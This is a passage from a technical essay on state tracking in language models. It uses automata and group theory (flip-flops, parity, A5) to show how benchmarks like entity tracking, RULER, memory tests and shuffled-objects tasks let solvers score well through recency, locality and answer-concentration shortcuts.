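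When m is small compared with √n, the chance of a merger is therefore close to m(m − 1)/2n, the number of pairs divided by n. The average wait for a merger is about 2n/(m(m − 1)) updates, which is n when two states are left, n/3 when three are left and n/6 when four are left. The waits for all the mergers, down to a single state, add up to about 2n, so merging the last two states takes about half the total time on average.

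The limiting distribution that Goh and colleagues derive gives a 61% chance that the composition is constant after 2n updates, and a 98% chance after 5n. Because the updates are independent and identically distributed, the same probabilities hold when counting back from the end of a list. With 120 states, the last 240 or so updates are usually enough to determine the answer. Five people can also be arranged in five rooms in 120 ways, but these states never merge if every update is a permutation.

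### Taking an automaton apart

Alice's room and the light switch formed one automaton with two parts, only one of which had updates that erased its past state. In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published a theorem that extends this decomposition to every finite automaton, using two types of part. A *flip-flop* is a one-bit memory with inputs that set it to 0, set it to 1, or leave it unchanged. A *simple group*, such as addition modulo a prime number, is a group that cannot be broken down into smaller groups.

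According to the theorem, a cascade of flip-flops and simple groups can simulate any finite automaton. Each part reads only the input and the current states of the parts before it. Every simple group in the cascade must come from the original automaton, so the construction can't add new invertible behaviour.

A short program with two variables, x and y, illustrates such a cascade. Each variable holds one digit, y starts at 0, and additions keep only the last digit of the sum.

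```
x = 3
y = y + x
x = 8
y = y + x
```

The value of y goes from 0 to 3 and then to 1. One part of the cascade stores x, which each assignment overwrites. The next part adds the current value of x to y, and x never depends on y. Addition modulo 10 splits further into addition modulo 2 and addition modulo 5, because the two remainders together determine the digit.

The third line overwrites the 3 in x, but y has already been computed from it. Changing the first line to "x = 4" would change the final y from 1 to 2. So a variable's old values still matter after it is overwritten if another variable's value depends on them.

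Algebraically, the updates of an automaton form a *monoid*, which is like a group except that its elements need not have inverses. The operation that builds a cascade is the *wreath product*. Each of its elements is a pair (f, u), where u updates the earlier part and f(x) is the update to the later part when the earlier part is in state x. Carrying out (f, u) and then (g, v) gives (h, uv), where

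h(x) = f(x) g(xu)

Here xu is the state of the earlier part after u, and updates are applied from left to right. The later part applies f(x) and then g(xu), the update for the earlier part's new state.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses this theorem to arrange its four kinds of assignment by the parts they require.

| Assignment | Example | Hardest part required | Name of the class |
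|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 | A latch, which can change only once | r-trivial |
| Overwrite by value | x = 4, later x = 2 | A flip-flop | aperiodic |
| Update from itself | x = x + 3, modulo a fixed number | Addition modulo a prime | solvable |
| Swap | x, y = y, x | A simple group in which order matters | general |

Each class contains the ones above it. "Aperiodic" means that repeating any one update eventually stops having an effect. Assigning 2 to x a second time changes nothing, but repeatedly flipping a switch keeps changing its state, with a period of two.

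Many-to-one updates don't always let a solver work out the final value from recent steps alone. Suppose x is a write-once variable, which starts empty and keeps the first value assigned to it. The line "x = 4" is many-to-one because it sends both "empty" and 4 to 4, but it leaves a 7 unchanged. No sequence of assignments sends 4 and 7 to the same value. The first assignment always determines the final value of x, so a solver who reads only the end of a long program can't tell what that value is.

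The place of swaps in the table depends on the number of variables. Rearrangements of up to four items can be broken down into additions modulo 2 and 3. An irreducible group in which order matters, A5, first appears with five items. The paper's StateBench benchmark includes problems with two and four variables, and by this criterion their swaps belong one level lower.

### How many steps can influence the answer

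The algebra also affects how many steps can influence an answer. According to the paper, this number grows more slowly than the number of steps n if the automaton is aperiodic, and in proportion to n otherwise. This rule relies on a remark by Amiri and colleagues, whose argument treats the two cases differently.

For an aperiodic automaton, the average number of influential positions over all inputs of length n grows no faster than some power of log n. Individual inputs can be far more sensitive, such as the string of all 1s under AND.

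If an automaton has a periodic part, there are two blocks of instructions, u and v, such that on lists made only from these blocks, the answer depends on how many times u appears, modulo some number greater than 1. Replacing any u with v, or the reverse, changes that count by one, so every block matters. With an aperiodic automaton, no choice of two blocks makes the answer on typical lists depend on every block in this way.

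A periodic part therefore makes long dependence possible, but doesn't guarantee it on a typical list. Consider a light with three equally likely instructions, "flip", "do nothing" and "turn off". The flips make the automaton periodic, but "turn off" is a reset, so only the last "turn off" and the lines after it can affect the answer. That is about three lines on average, however long the list is. If the designer removes "turn off", every line matters. The algebra of the whole instruction set doesn't record how often each instruction appears, so it can't be used to distinguish typical lists generated with "turn off" from those generated without it.

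In practice, update types can still differ widely. In StateBench, the median share of steps at which a changed value could affect the output is 8% for both write-once and overwriting problems, and about 75% for self-updates and swaps.

### When the last write is the right answer

The flip-flop is also a test in its own right. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) generated strings of 256 instructions, each followed by a bit. The bit after "write" is stored in memory, the bit after "ignore" is a random distraction, and the bit after "read" must equal the one in memory. The model has to predict the bits that follow "read".

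In the standard mix, 10% of the instructions are writes, 10% are reads and 80% are ignores. Writes and earlier reads both show what is in memory, so one instruction in five determines the answer. By the recent-steps formula, the last ten instructions again determine the answer in 89% of cases, and guessing at random in the rest brings the accuracy to 95%. In a sparse mix with 98% ignores, the last ten instructions determine only 18% of the answers, and this solver's accuracy falls to 59%.

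A solver that finds the last write, however far back it is, gets full marks on either mix. A transformer can do this with a single attention head, a component that looks up information at earlier positions. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a construction in which the head scores writes above everything else and adds a small bonus that grows with position. The most recent write therefore gets the highest score, and the head copies its bit without working through the successive states of the memory.

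Liu and colleagues designed the test to measure whether a model can retrieve a stored bit and ignore what lies in between, so a model that finds the last write is doing what the test measures. Finding the last write would be a shortcut only if someone presented the score as evidence that a model can carry out 256 dependent steps. Looking only at the last ten instructions is a shortcut under both interpretations, because it can miss the stored bit.

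Finding the last write still requires attention to a long stretch of text. If that write is 200 instructions back, the answer depends on every instruction since, because any of them could have been a write of the opposite bit. But a solver who can't read one of those instructions can assume it changed nothing and be right 99.5% of the time, because only 1% of instructions in the sparse mix are writes, and half of those would store the same bit anyway.

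Although the algorithm is simple, the transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on the standard mix in 2023 made occasional errors on sparse strings and on dense ones, where only 10% of the instructions were ignores. A limited window can't explain the errors on dense strings, because the instruction just before a read reveals the stored bit 90% of the time there. A small recurrent network, which updates a stored state after every symbol, made no errors in any of 100 training runs.

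## Benchmarks that let a model ignore most of the history

In the flip-flop test, a single write decides each answer by design. Many other benchmarks also let a solver skip most of the text, though this is often harder to see from the task description. Three properties make this possible.

A task has *recency* if the last write to the queried item determines the answer. It has *locality* if only the steps that name the queried item matter, wherever they appear in the list. It has *answer concentration* if many starting points lead to the same answer, so a solver can often give that answer without following the steps.

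### Boxes and their contents

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) describe the contents of some boxes, list operations that change them, and ask a language model what one box holds at the end. In one example with seven boxes, Box 0 starts with an apple, Box 1 with a peach, and Box 2 with a clock and a jar. Someone puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2, and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 now holds the peach, the watch and the apple.

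A solver asked about Box 1 can ignore the jar and the starting contents of Boxes 2 to 6. It can also ignore what else is in Box 0, because the instruction names the apple. If the instruction had been "move everything in Box 0 to Box 1", the solver would have had to work out what Box 0 contained.

The task has recency as well as locality. The last sentence that names an object either places it in a box or takes it away, and earlier sentences about that object don't matter, so the answer is every object whose last mention places it in the queried box. A solver can look up each object separately, without working out what the boxes contain at any intermediate step. This rule is exact as long as each object has a unique name and nobody removes an object from a box it isn't in. Both conditions hold in the dataset.

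*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) partly accounts for this by reporting accuracy separately for each number of operations that affect the queried box. When that number is zero, a model can answer correctly by copying the initial description. The study also compares models with a baseline that picks up to three objects mentioned in the same clause as the box. This baseline uses locality without interpreting the operations.

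Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined how models solve the task internally. They used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. They used one set to test whether they could read which box each object was in, and another to test whether they could read only if each object was in the queried box. Both sets used the model's activity at the last word before the answer.

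In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for all the boxes were right less than 30% of the time about objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12%. The probes for the queried box were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was about 50%. The model thus seems to collect facts about one box once it knows which box the question is about, rather than keeping track of all seven as it reads.

The model could still have applied the relevant operations one after another at that point, using its successive layers. If so, the earlier contents of the box should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents. Tang and colleagues found no such order and conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel. They contrast this with the permutation tasks of Li and colleagues, where trained models did combine updates through their layers. They suspect the difference arises because the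 box operations name the objects they move.

A failed probe is weak evidence by itself, since the model might store the information in a form that the classifier can't read. But the account also predicts particular mistakes.

### What "remove" does

When a text says that someone removed the jar from Box 2, the model has to avoid listing the jar. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks the word "jar" with a signal that makes the jar a less likely answer for every box, not just Box 2. This causes no errors in the original dataset, because there is only one jar, so once it is removed it isn't in any box.

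They then wrote 300 examples of each of three situations in which such a signal should give the wrong answer. The percentages show how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is in another box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two objects share a name | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
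| The object comes back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat example is open to dispute, since a helpful reader might assume that the speaker got the box number wrong and wanted the hat removed anyway. The pills example doesn't allow that reading. The peach example is the most informative about the smaller model, CodeLlama-13B, because the last-mention rule gives the right answer there. The model's errors on it therefore show that it was partly ignoring the order of the operations rather than following that rule. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this mistake.

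Erasing the signal at one layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures with hats and pills, which supports the proposed cause. It worked less well for the returning objects (24% for the smaller model and 50% for the larger), where a model also has to put two operations in order.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) objects that numbered boxes are unlike anything people track when they read. It finds that in more natural stories, models with under a billion parameters can track entities, and larger ones do better than human readers. Earlier work with boxes had suggested that a model needed at least 7 billion parameters and extensive training on code. This is a good reason not to treat box scores as a measure of reading ability, but it doesn't conflict with the findings about mechanism, because a model that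 gathers the relevant sentences at the end could do well on stories too.

### More people, easier questions

Locality can also appear in tasks made of swaps, where the final arrangement depends on every step. In one task from *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, people standing in a line swap places, and the model has to determine whether one person is now to the left or right of another. Accuracy was no lower with five people than with three, although the researchers had expected the task to be harder with five. They suggest that with more people, the swaps more often leave the queried pair in their original order.

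A short calculation supports this. Suppose each swap and the queried pair are random, and a solver ignores the swaps and answers from the starting order. With three people, it is right 44% of the time after an odd number of swaps and 56% after an even number, which matches the paper's measured averages for this strategy. With five people, it is right 70% of the time after one swap, 60% after two and 55% after three.

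A version added to remove this advantage asks only about pairs whose order has changed. But "left" and "right" are the only options, so the correct answer is always the opposite of the starting order. A model that learns this can still answer correctly while ignoring every swap.

### Variable tracking in long documents

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, test whether models can use texts of up to 128,000 tokens. One of their tasks, called variable tracking, hides lines such as these among thousands of filler sentences about green grass and blue sky:

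```
VAR X1 = 12345
VAR X2 = X1
VAR X3 = X2
```

The model has to list every variable with the value 12345. No line overwrites a variable, so the task involves no change of state, and the lines would mean the same in any order.

The standard setting has a single chain of five variables, all with the same value, and the prompt states that there are five. The right answer is therefore every variable name in the text, so a solver can list them without reading what any line assigns. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 already averaged 99.9% on this task in 2024. Llama 3.1 70B scored 99.9% at 64,000 tokens and 59.2% at 128,000. The chain was equally long in both cases, so the drop reflects the length of the text rather than the number of steps.

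If there is a second chain with a different value, the solver must use the links to tell the chains apart. When Hsieh and colleagues added chains, the model Yi-34B sometimes returned variables from the wrong one.

### When the last write decides

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) checked whether models needed more than the most recent text in the Children's Book Test, which shows 20 sentences from a story and asks for a missing word in the 21st. For three of the four kinds of missing word, a small neural network that saw only the last of the 20 sentences did about as well as one that saw all 20. For names, the scores were 22.8% and 22.6%.

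That result shows that the network gained little from the first 19 sentences, but they may still have contained useful information. A stronger model in the same paper found the missing name 74.9% of the time. A baseline with limited input can reveal a shortcut, but a weak model may do equally well with and without the full text because it can't use all of it.

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* includes, alongside its swap tasks, a task in which the most recent steps can determine the answer. Five switches control the lights in three rooms, and pressing a switch sets certain lights on or off regardless of their previous state. Each room responds to four of the five switches, so if the presses are random, the last press determines 80% of the answers and the last two determine 96%, by the recent-steps formula.

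The same model can score very differently on the two kinds of task. After ten updates, Llama 3 70B with a chain of thought answered 98% of questions about the lights correctly, but only 84% of those about people in a line and 62% of those about objects that people had swapped. Someone who saw only the score for the lights would conclude that the model handles ten updates reliably. GPT-4o scored almost perfectly on all three tasks, so they were too easy to show any difference for that model.

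A model can still score poorly when the last step is usually enough. Without a chain of thought, Mixtral's score fell from 72% after one press to 41% after ten, while a solver given only the last press would get about 90%.

### Memory systems for agents

An AI agent that works with someone over weeks needs to store facts from earlier sessions, some of which later change. LongMemEval, a widely used test of such memory, includes questions in which a later session changes a fact from an earlier one. *Supersede* (2026) uses these questions to study how agents update what they have stored. *Harness the Memory* (2026), which compares memory benchmarks, notes that such questions ask for the current value and that one benchmark uses a serial number to show which statement is newer. *Memory Tax* (2026) instructs the model in its prompt to trust the most recent memory when memories disagree because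 something has changed over time, unless the question concerns an earlier time.

A solver that finds the newest relevant statement would do well on all of these questions, yet memory systems often fail them. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites two memory systems, Mem0 and Zep, that scored 18% and 7% on simple questions about updated facts. It also cites a system whose accuracy on updates fell from 68% to 28% as conversations became 24 times longer.

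"The last write" is easy to identify only when every write names its variable in the same way. In ordinary conversation, two statements can describe the same fact in different words. *StaleBench* (2026) tested whether a language model could decide which stored statement, if any, a new one replaces. The model did worse than a mechanical matcher that had a table of alternative names. Because the model didn't have that table, the result is weak evidence about which is the better judge, but designers of memory systems often rely on a model to make this decision without one.

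In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which the latest statement about a fact sometimes gives the wrong answer. For example, a project might have 1,600 annotators and therefore need five external ones. Later the project changes to 1,200 annotators, but nobody mentions the external ones again. The latest statement about them still gives five, so a solver has to recalculate how many are needed.

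Each conversation is generated from a small program, and running all the program's steps gives the right answer. Several shortcut strategies are also run, such as trusting the latest mention, choosing the most frequent value or repeating a calculated value without updating it. A conversation counts as a trap if at least one shortcut gives a different answer from the full calculation. Other conversations test for the opposite mistake of discarding an old decision that still holds.

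With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model, the best existing approach scored 20.5%, and the model scored 14.9% when given the whole conversation. Fan and colleagues' system, which records which facts depend on which others, scored 36.3%. They switched off the model's reasoning in all these tests and chose conversations that would defeat simple strategies, so the scores don't measure how often memory fails in ordinary use.

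The same researchers found a different pattern in LongMemEval. When the model received all the relevant evidence, it failed 36 of 306 questions. Judges attributed 16 of these failures to outdated information, including two of the eight on questions about a changed fact and ten of the 14 on questions that combined several sessions. The numbers are small, but they suggest that finding the latest value was not this model's main problem when it had the evidence.

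### Old values that come back

Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when earlier information disrupts the recall of newer information. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tests language models for this with lists of successive values, such as a patient's blood pressure readings of 120, 128 and 125. The model has to report the current value, which the prompt identifies as the last one in the list.

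In the main experiment, 46 such variables each received between 3 and 400 values, in mixed order. At the longest setting, the list has 18,400 entries, but a reader starting from the end would find all 46 variables within about 200 entries on average, so the task depends very heavily on recent entries.

Accuracy nevertheless fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores, and all but one dropped to zero at 400 updates per variable, while the largest models lost less accuracy. With few updates, the wrong answers were usually values from just before the final value. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the list, and eventually many had never appeared in it.

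The length of the text does not fully explain this. In another experiment, Wang and Sun kept the list the same and varied how many of the 46 variables they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right about two variables but less than 5% of the time about all 46. Input length can't explain this drop, but asking about more variables also requires a longer answer, which may contribute alongside interference. Telling the models to forget the earlier values helped very little.

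*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, earlier values disrupted the recall of later ones more than the reverse. Wrong answers tended to be values from early in the list, and more than 97% of them showed no sign of uncertainty.

These errors are the opposite of what a recency heuristic would produce. A solver that looked only at the end of the list would have done well, so the models that failed cannot have been using that shortcut reliably. A low score on such a task is poor evidence that a model can't carry out a long series of updates, because the task doesn't require it to. The models failed at retrieval, and this failure can be severe even when a few lines of ordinary code would solve the problem.

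### From the first entity to the last

When answers are concentrated on a few options, a solver may not need to look up any step. Kaushik and Lipton found an early example in bAbI, a set of 20 tasks made of short generated stories with questions. They trained a network on stories paired with randomly assigned questions, so that only the story could help it predict the answer. It still scored above 50% on 14 of the tasks, and on one it reached 86%, compared with 100% when it had the right questions. This is probably because the stories use templates and a vocabulary of only 150 words, which leaves few plausible answers.

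Questions that combine several facts can have the same weakness. One example in Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Games that year. The first step is many-to-one, because the answer is the same for everyone born in 1984.

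A model could skip the year in two ways. Its training texts may often mention Scarlett Johansson together with the United States, so the name alone suggests the answer. Or it may guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that models form an internal representation of the intermediate fact when they reason through it, but not when they use a direct link.

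Yang and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset to exclude both routes. They started with about 100,000 questions and searched some 4.8 billion documents for texts that mention both the first entity and the answer. They removed every question with such a match, which left 7,232. They also left out questions whose wording reveals the intermediate fact, such as the country of the University of Washington, and relations with very few possible answers, such as a person's blood type.

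To catch guesses, the researchers asked each model the question again without the name, as in "the year the person was born". If the model still gave the right answer, they didn't count the question for that model. They also counted only questions for which the model knew both separate facts, and discarded answers in which it wrote out the intermediate fact.

Without these precautions, average scores were about three times higher on a comparable set of questions. In an older dataset, the first entity and the answer appeared together in at least one document for 85% of the questions, which made a shortcut possible whether or not a model used it. The filter may also make questions harder by removing more of those about famous people, who appear in more documents. Requiring that the model can state both facts reduces this problem, but it may still not have learned them well enough to use them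 in a longer chain.

The filter also changed what the dataset measures. About 96% of the remaining questions have a year as the intermediate fact, and 62% ask who won something, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in the year someone was born. GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the questions correctly without writing out the intermediate fact. It scored 84.5% when that fact was a country and 5.7% when it was a year, so its overall score mostly reflects how it handles years. When it could write out the steps, it scored 92.8% overall.

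## Partial knowledge that still earns points

When every update is invertible, no later line can erase an earlier one, so reading only the end of the list doesn't help. A solver may still score well without working out the whole final state. The question may ask for only part of it, or the solver may be able to calculate a property that rules out most wrong answers.

### Asking about one person

Suppose five people in five rooms swap in pairs, as in Lee's documents, but the question asks only which room Alice is in. Because the lines name people, a solver working forwards has to track everybody, while one working backwards needs only one name at a time. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program starts x, y and z at 0, 1 and 2, then swaps x with y, y with z, and x with y again.

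We can find the final x by working backward. The last swap gives x the value of y, the swap before it gives y the value of z, and the first swap doesn't change z. So x ends as 2, the starting value of z, and it would do so even without the first swap.

In the room task, the solver starts with Alice at the last line and works backward, switching to the other name whenever a line involves the current one. Each swap involves two of the five people, so a random line involves the current name with probability 2/5. On average, 60% of the lines could be deleted together without changing the answer, but a solver can't tell which lines these are without following the chain of names.

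The answer still depends counterfactually on every line, because replacing an irrelevant swap with one that involves the current name would change it. Only the guess rate changes. If the missing line is a uniformly random reshuffle, the guess rate rises from 1/120 to 1/5. If it is a random swap, the guess rate rises from 10% to 60%, since the solver can assume that the swap didn't involve the current name. With m missing swaps it is

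1/5 + (4/5) × (1/2)^m

or 40% for two missing swaps and 30% for three.

Missing a swap is less likely to change the answer when more people or objects are involved. With 52 cards and a question about one of them, a solver who misses one random swap is still right 96% of the time. With three people the problem disappears, because one random swap leaves an object equally likely to be with any of them. The hand-swapping task in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* has three people and asks what one of them holds. Answering from the starting positions scored between 29% and 40% after one to ten swaps, and 34% on average, which is about the same as guessing.

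With swaps, a solver can't easily tell which lines are irrelevant. The same paper also tested a version in which people move along a line by a stated number of units, as in "Entity A moves 5 units to the left". Each move is also invertible, but it affects only the person it names, so a solver comparing two people can skip every line about the third. The models did better on this version than on swaps. In their written working, they picked out one person's moves and added them up (5 + 3 − 2 = 6) instead of updating everyone in turn.

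### What parity gives away

A solver can work out whether the final arrangement is even or odd without tracking anyone's position. As Li and colleagues note, the parities of the steps add up, modulo 2, to the parity of the result. If every line is a single swap, the solver only has to count the lines. After 1,000 swaps the arrangement must be even, which leaves 60 of the 120 possible arrangements. If the lines are arbitrary permutations, the solver has to work out each one's parity, and one missing line can leave the final parity unknown. Li and colleagues found that some trained models learn to calculate parity first.

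How much parity helps depends on how many people the question covers.

| People asked about | Possible answers | Possible answers if parity is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 or 5 | 120 | 60 |

Once three people have rooms, the other two can fill the remaining rooms in two ways, which differ by a swap, so one is even and the other odd. A solver who has followed three people can therefore use parity to place the last two, though parity alone doesn't help find any three people's rooms. After a long list of swaps, a solver who knows only the parity is as likely to guess all five rooms correctly as the rooms of three given people.

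### Multiple choice

Parity helps more when the solver only has to pick the answer from a list. Suppose a question offers five final arrangements, one correct and four drawn at random. About half of all arrangements have the wrong parity, so each wrong option has about a 1/2 chance of passing a parity check. The solver can discard the options that fail and guess among the rest.

| Wrong options that survive | Probability | Chance of guessing right |
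|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Multiplying each probability by the chance beside it and adding the results gives 31/80, or 38.75%. The exact figure is 38.9%, because only 59 of the 119 wrong arrangements have the right parity. So a solver that counts lines and ignores the names scores about 39%, where guessing gives 20%. In general, if there are k options and each wrong one survives with probability q, the expected score is

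(1 − (1 − q)^k) / (kq)

The size of this advantage depends on the wrong options. If all four have the same parity as the correct answer, the score returns to 20%. But a designer who wants plausible near misses might make each wrong option by swapping two people in the correct answer. All four then have the wrong parity, and counting the lines is enough for full marks.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* supplies one correct and four incorrect final states with each StateBench problem. In its hardest class, programs mix swaps with lines that write new values, so counting swaps reveals little about the final state. A solver could still look for the last new value that the program wrote. Later swaps can only move that value, so it must appear in the final state, and the solver can discard any option without it. This check doesn't help if all the wrong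 options contain the value, or if the model has to write out the final state, as the leading commercial models did in the paper's tests.

### Coarser answers

Parity is a coarser answer that a solver can calculate exactly while ignoring most of what each step does. Addition modulo 60 has several such answers. Shakerinava and colleagues use the list 51, 20, 4, 49, which adds up to 4 modulo 60. A solver who reads only the last digits (1, 0, 4 and 9) gets a total ending in 4. Because 60 is a multiple of 10, the true answer must also end in 4, which leaves six possibilities instead of 60.

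For this to work, the solver must be able to sort the steps into classes so that the class of a product depends only on the classes of its factors. A *subgroup* is a part of a group that is itself a group. A subgroup N is *normal* if g n g⁻¹ is in N for every g in the group and every n in N. In other words, doing g, then an element of N, then undoing g always has the same effect as some element of N.

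Each class consists of all the products g n for one fixed g. Take one element from the class of g and another from the class of h, and multiply them from left to right:

(g n)(h m) = (g h)(h⁻¹ n h) m

Because N is normal, h⁻¹ n h is in N. The result is therefore g h followed by an element of N, so it falls in the class of g h whichever n and m were chosen. The classes themselves form a group, called the *quotient group* G/N. For parity, N is the set of even permutations and the quotient has two elements, even and odd.

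A solver that has worked out the coarse answer may be able to find the rest in the same way. Shakerinava and colleagues do this for S3, the six arrangements of three items. They write every permutation as an optional swap followed by zero, one or two rotations. One counter tracks the parity and needs no other counter. A second tracks the rotation and depends on the first, because it moves forwards while the parity is even and backwards while it is odd.

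### Four items, layer by layer

S4, the 24 arrangements of four items, takes three layers. Suppose Alice, Bob, Carl and David start in rooms 1 to 4, and each line tells the occupants of two numbered rooms to swap. There are three ways to divide the four people into two pairs, and three ways to divide the rooms:

| Pairs of people | Pairs of rooms at the start |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob, Carl and David | 1 and 2, 3 and 4 |
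| Alice and Carl, Bob and David | 1 and 3, 2 and 4 |
| Alice and David, Bob and Carl | 1 and 4, 2 and 3 |

Any rearrangement of the people reorders the left column relative to the right. Swapping rooms 1 and 2 leaves the top row unchanged and exchanges the two lower entries on the left, and so does swapping rooms 3 and 4. A solver can therefore treat these two instructions as the same and track the three entries instead of the four people.

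For example, swapping rooms 1 and 2 and then rooms 2 and 3 turns ABCD into BCAD. A solver who follows only the pairs learns that Bob and Carl are in rooms 1 and 2 or rooms 3 and 4, and that Alice and Bob are in rooms 1 and 3 or rooms 2 and 4. Four arrangements fit: BCAD, CBDA, ADBC and DACB. If a question has five options and the wrong ones are random, guessing among the options that fit scores 76% on average.

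This shortcut uses the normal subgroup made up of the identity and the three *double swaps*, each of which swaps two people and also swaps the other two. These four permutations leave the table unchanged. The table has six possible states and behaves like S3, so parity and a rotation count determine it.

| Layer | Possible values | Arrangements still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 12 |
| Rotation of the three ways of pairing | 3 | 4 |
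| Which double swap, if any | 4 | 1 |

Each of these layers is commutative, meaning that order doesn't matter within it. A group that can be broken into such layers is *solvable*. A group is *simple* if its only normal subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone, which means it has no coarser answer of this kind. Addition modulo a prime is both simple and solvable, because it is a single commutative layer.

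Solvability affects how many layers a neural network needs, and Liu and colleagues used the same decomposition to build their shortcuts. But a network that can represent a solution built this way won't necessarily learn it. Shakerinava and colleagues trained two-layer versions of a recurrent design that can represent their scheme for S3 exactly. After training on lists of up to 60 steps, none reached 90% accuracy on lists of 100 steps or more. When the researchers started training close to the known solution, the network learned it and handled lists at least four times as long as those in training.

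### Why five items are different

With five items, the decomposition stops after parity. The 60 even permutations form the group A5, which is simple. A short count proves it. If a normal subgroup contains a permutation n, it must contain every g n g⁻¹, which is the same kind of rearrangement applied to other people. A5 therefore falls into families that a normal subgroup must include or leave out as a whole:

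- the identity, alone in its family
- 15 double swaps
- 20 rotations of three people
- 24 rotations of all five, in two families of 12

The size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group, which is 60. Every subgroup contains the identity. Adding some but not all of the other families to the identity gives 13, 16, 21, 25, 28, 33, 36, 40, 45 or 48 elements, and none of these numbers divides 60.

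The construction for four items breaks down with five because the set of double swaps and the identity is no longer closed. Among four people, two different double swaps in a row give the third, and repeating one gives the identity. With a fifth person, swapping Alice with Bob and Carl with David, then Alice with Bob and Carl with Eve, rotates Carl, David and Eve, which is neither a double swap nor the identity.

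The 60-element group A5 is not solvable, because it isn't commutative and its only normal subgroups are itself and the trivial group. Addition modulo 60 has the same number of elements, but a model can get part of the answer by tracking the sum modulo 2, 3, 4, 5 or another divisor of 60.

A solver can have partial knowledge of the answer even though A5 is simple. Following one person through the steps narrows the 60 even arrangements to 12. This is a different kind of partial knowledge, because a solver can't get it by sorting the steps into classes. Suppose one helper reports that the first half of a list takes the person in room 1 to room 3, and another reports that the second half takes the person in room 1 to room 4. These reports don't determine where the person who started in room 1 ends up, because the second helper followed somebody else. Two helpers who each report the parity of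 their half can add the two to get the parity of the whole list.

On multiple-choice questions about all five rooms, following one person raises the score more than tracking parity does. The scores below are again for questions with five options, where the four wrong ones are drawn at random from all 119 wrong arrangements.

| What the solver knows | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Parity | 39% |
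| One person's room | 68% |
| Both | 83% |

A solver can thus score 83% on a task built from a non-solvable group using only one person's location and whether the number of swaps is even. If it has to write out all five rooms, the same information gives it a 1 in 12 chance of being correct.

### Lists that end where they began

Some random lists of swaps return everybody to their starting places, so a solver can correctly answer "nobody moved" without reading the list. With five people, this happens in about one in 60 lists with a large even number of swaps, and never with an odd number. Using an odd number makes this guess always wrong, though it doesn't make the answer harder to guess overall. This is useful because a model that fails to track the swaps may repeat the starting state.

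In one of Lee's five documents with 1,000 swaps, everyone ended up back in their starting room. The chance of this happening in at least one of five such documents is about 8%. GPT-6.2 Sol answered four of the five correctly, including this one, so it solved three of the four in which anyone ended up in a different room.

Lee also counted how many people each answer placed correctly. "Nobody moved" averaged 1.4 out of five, and three models scored lower: GPT-6.1 Terra with 1.2, GPT-6 Luna with 0.8 and Qwen3.5-397B with 0.6. A random arrangement places one person correctly on average, and the average over five documents typically varies by about 0.45 either way, so these scores don't show that the models did worse than guessing. The 1.4 is high largely because of the one returning document, where "nobody moved" got all five people right, compared with an average of 0.5 on the other four. Lee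 writes that Qwen returned the starting rooms, but it can't have done so every time, or it would have solved the returning document.

Scoring each person separately also makes short lists of swaps look easier. After one swap, the answer "nobody moved" is correct for three of the five people, although the full answer is always wrong.

Returns to the starting object are much more common when the question is about one person. With five people and five random swaps, the queried person ends with their original object 22.5% of the time. In 8% of lists, no swap involves that person. The Tracking Shuffled Objects task in BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used set of difficult tests, asks what one person holds after as many swaps as there are people. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), everyone in the task's problems takes part in at least one swap, and the same pair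 never swaps twice in a row.

Under these rules, the queried person must take part in at least one swap, and no swap can be immediately reversed. But Alice can still swap with Bob, Carl with David, and Alice with Bob again, which gives Alice back her original object. The rules also don't make every swap relevant, since a solver who reads backwards from the queried person still has to act on only about two of the five lines.

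## Depending on every step versus computing in sequence

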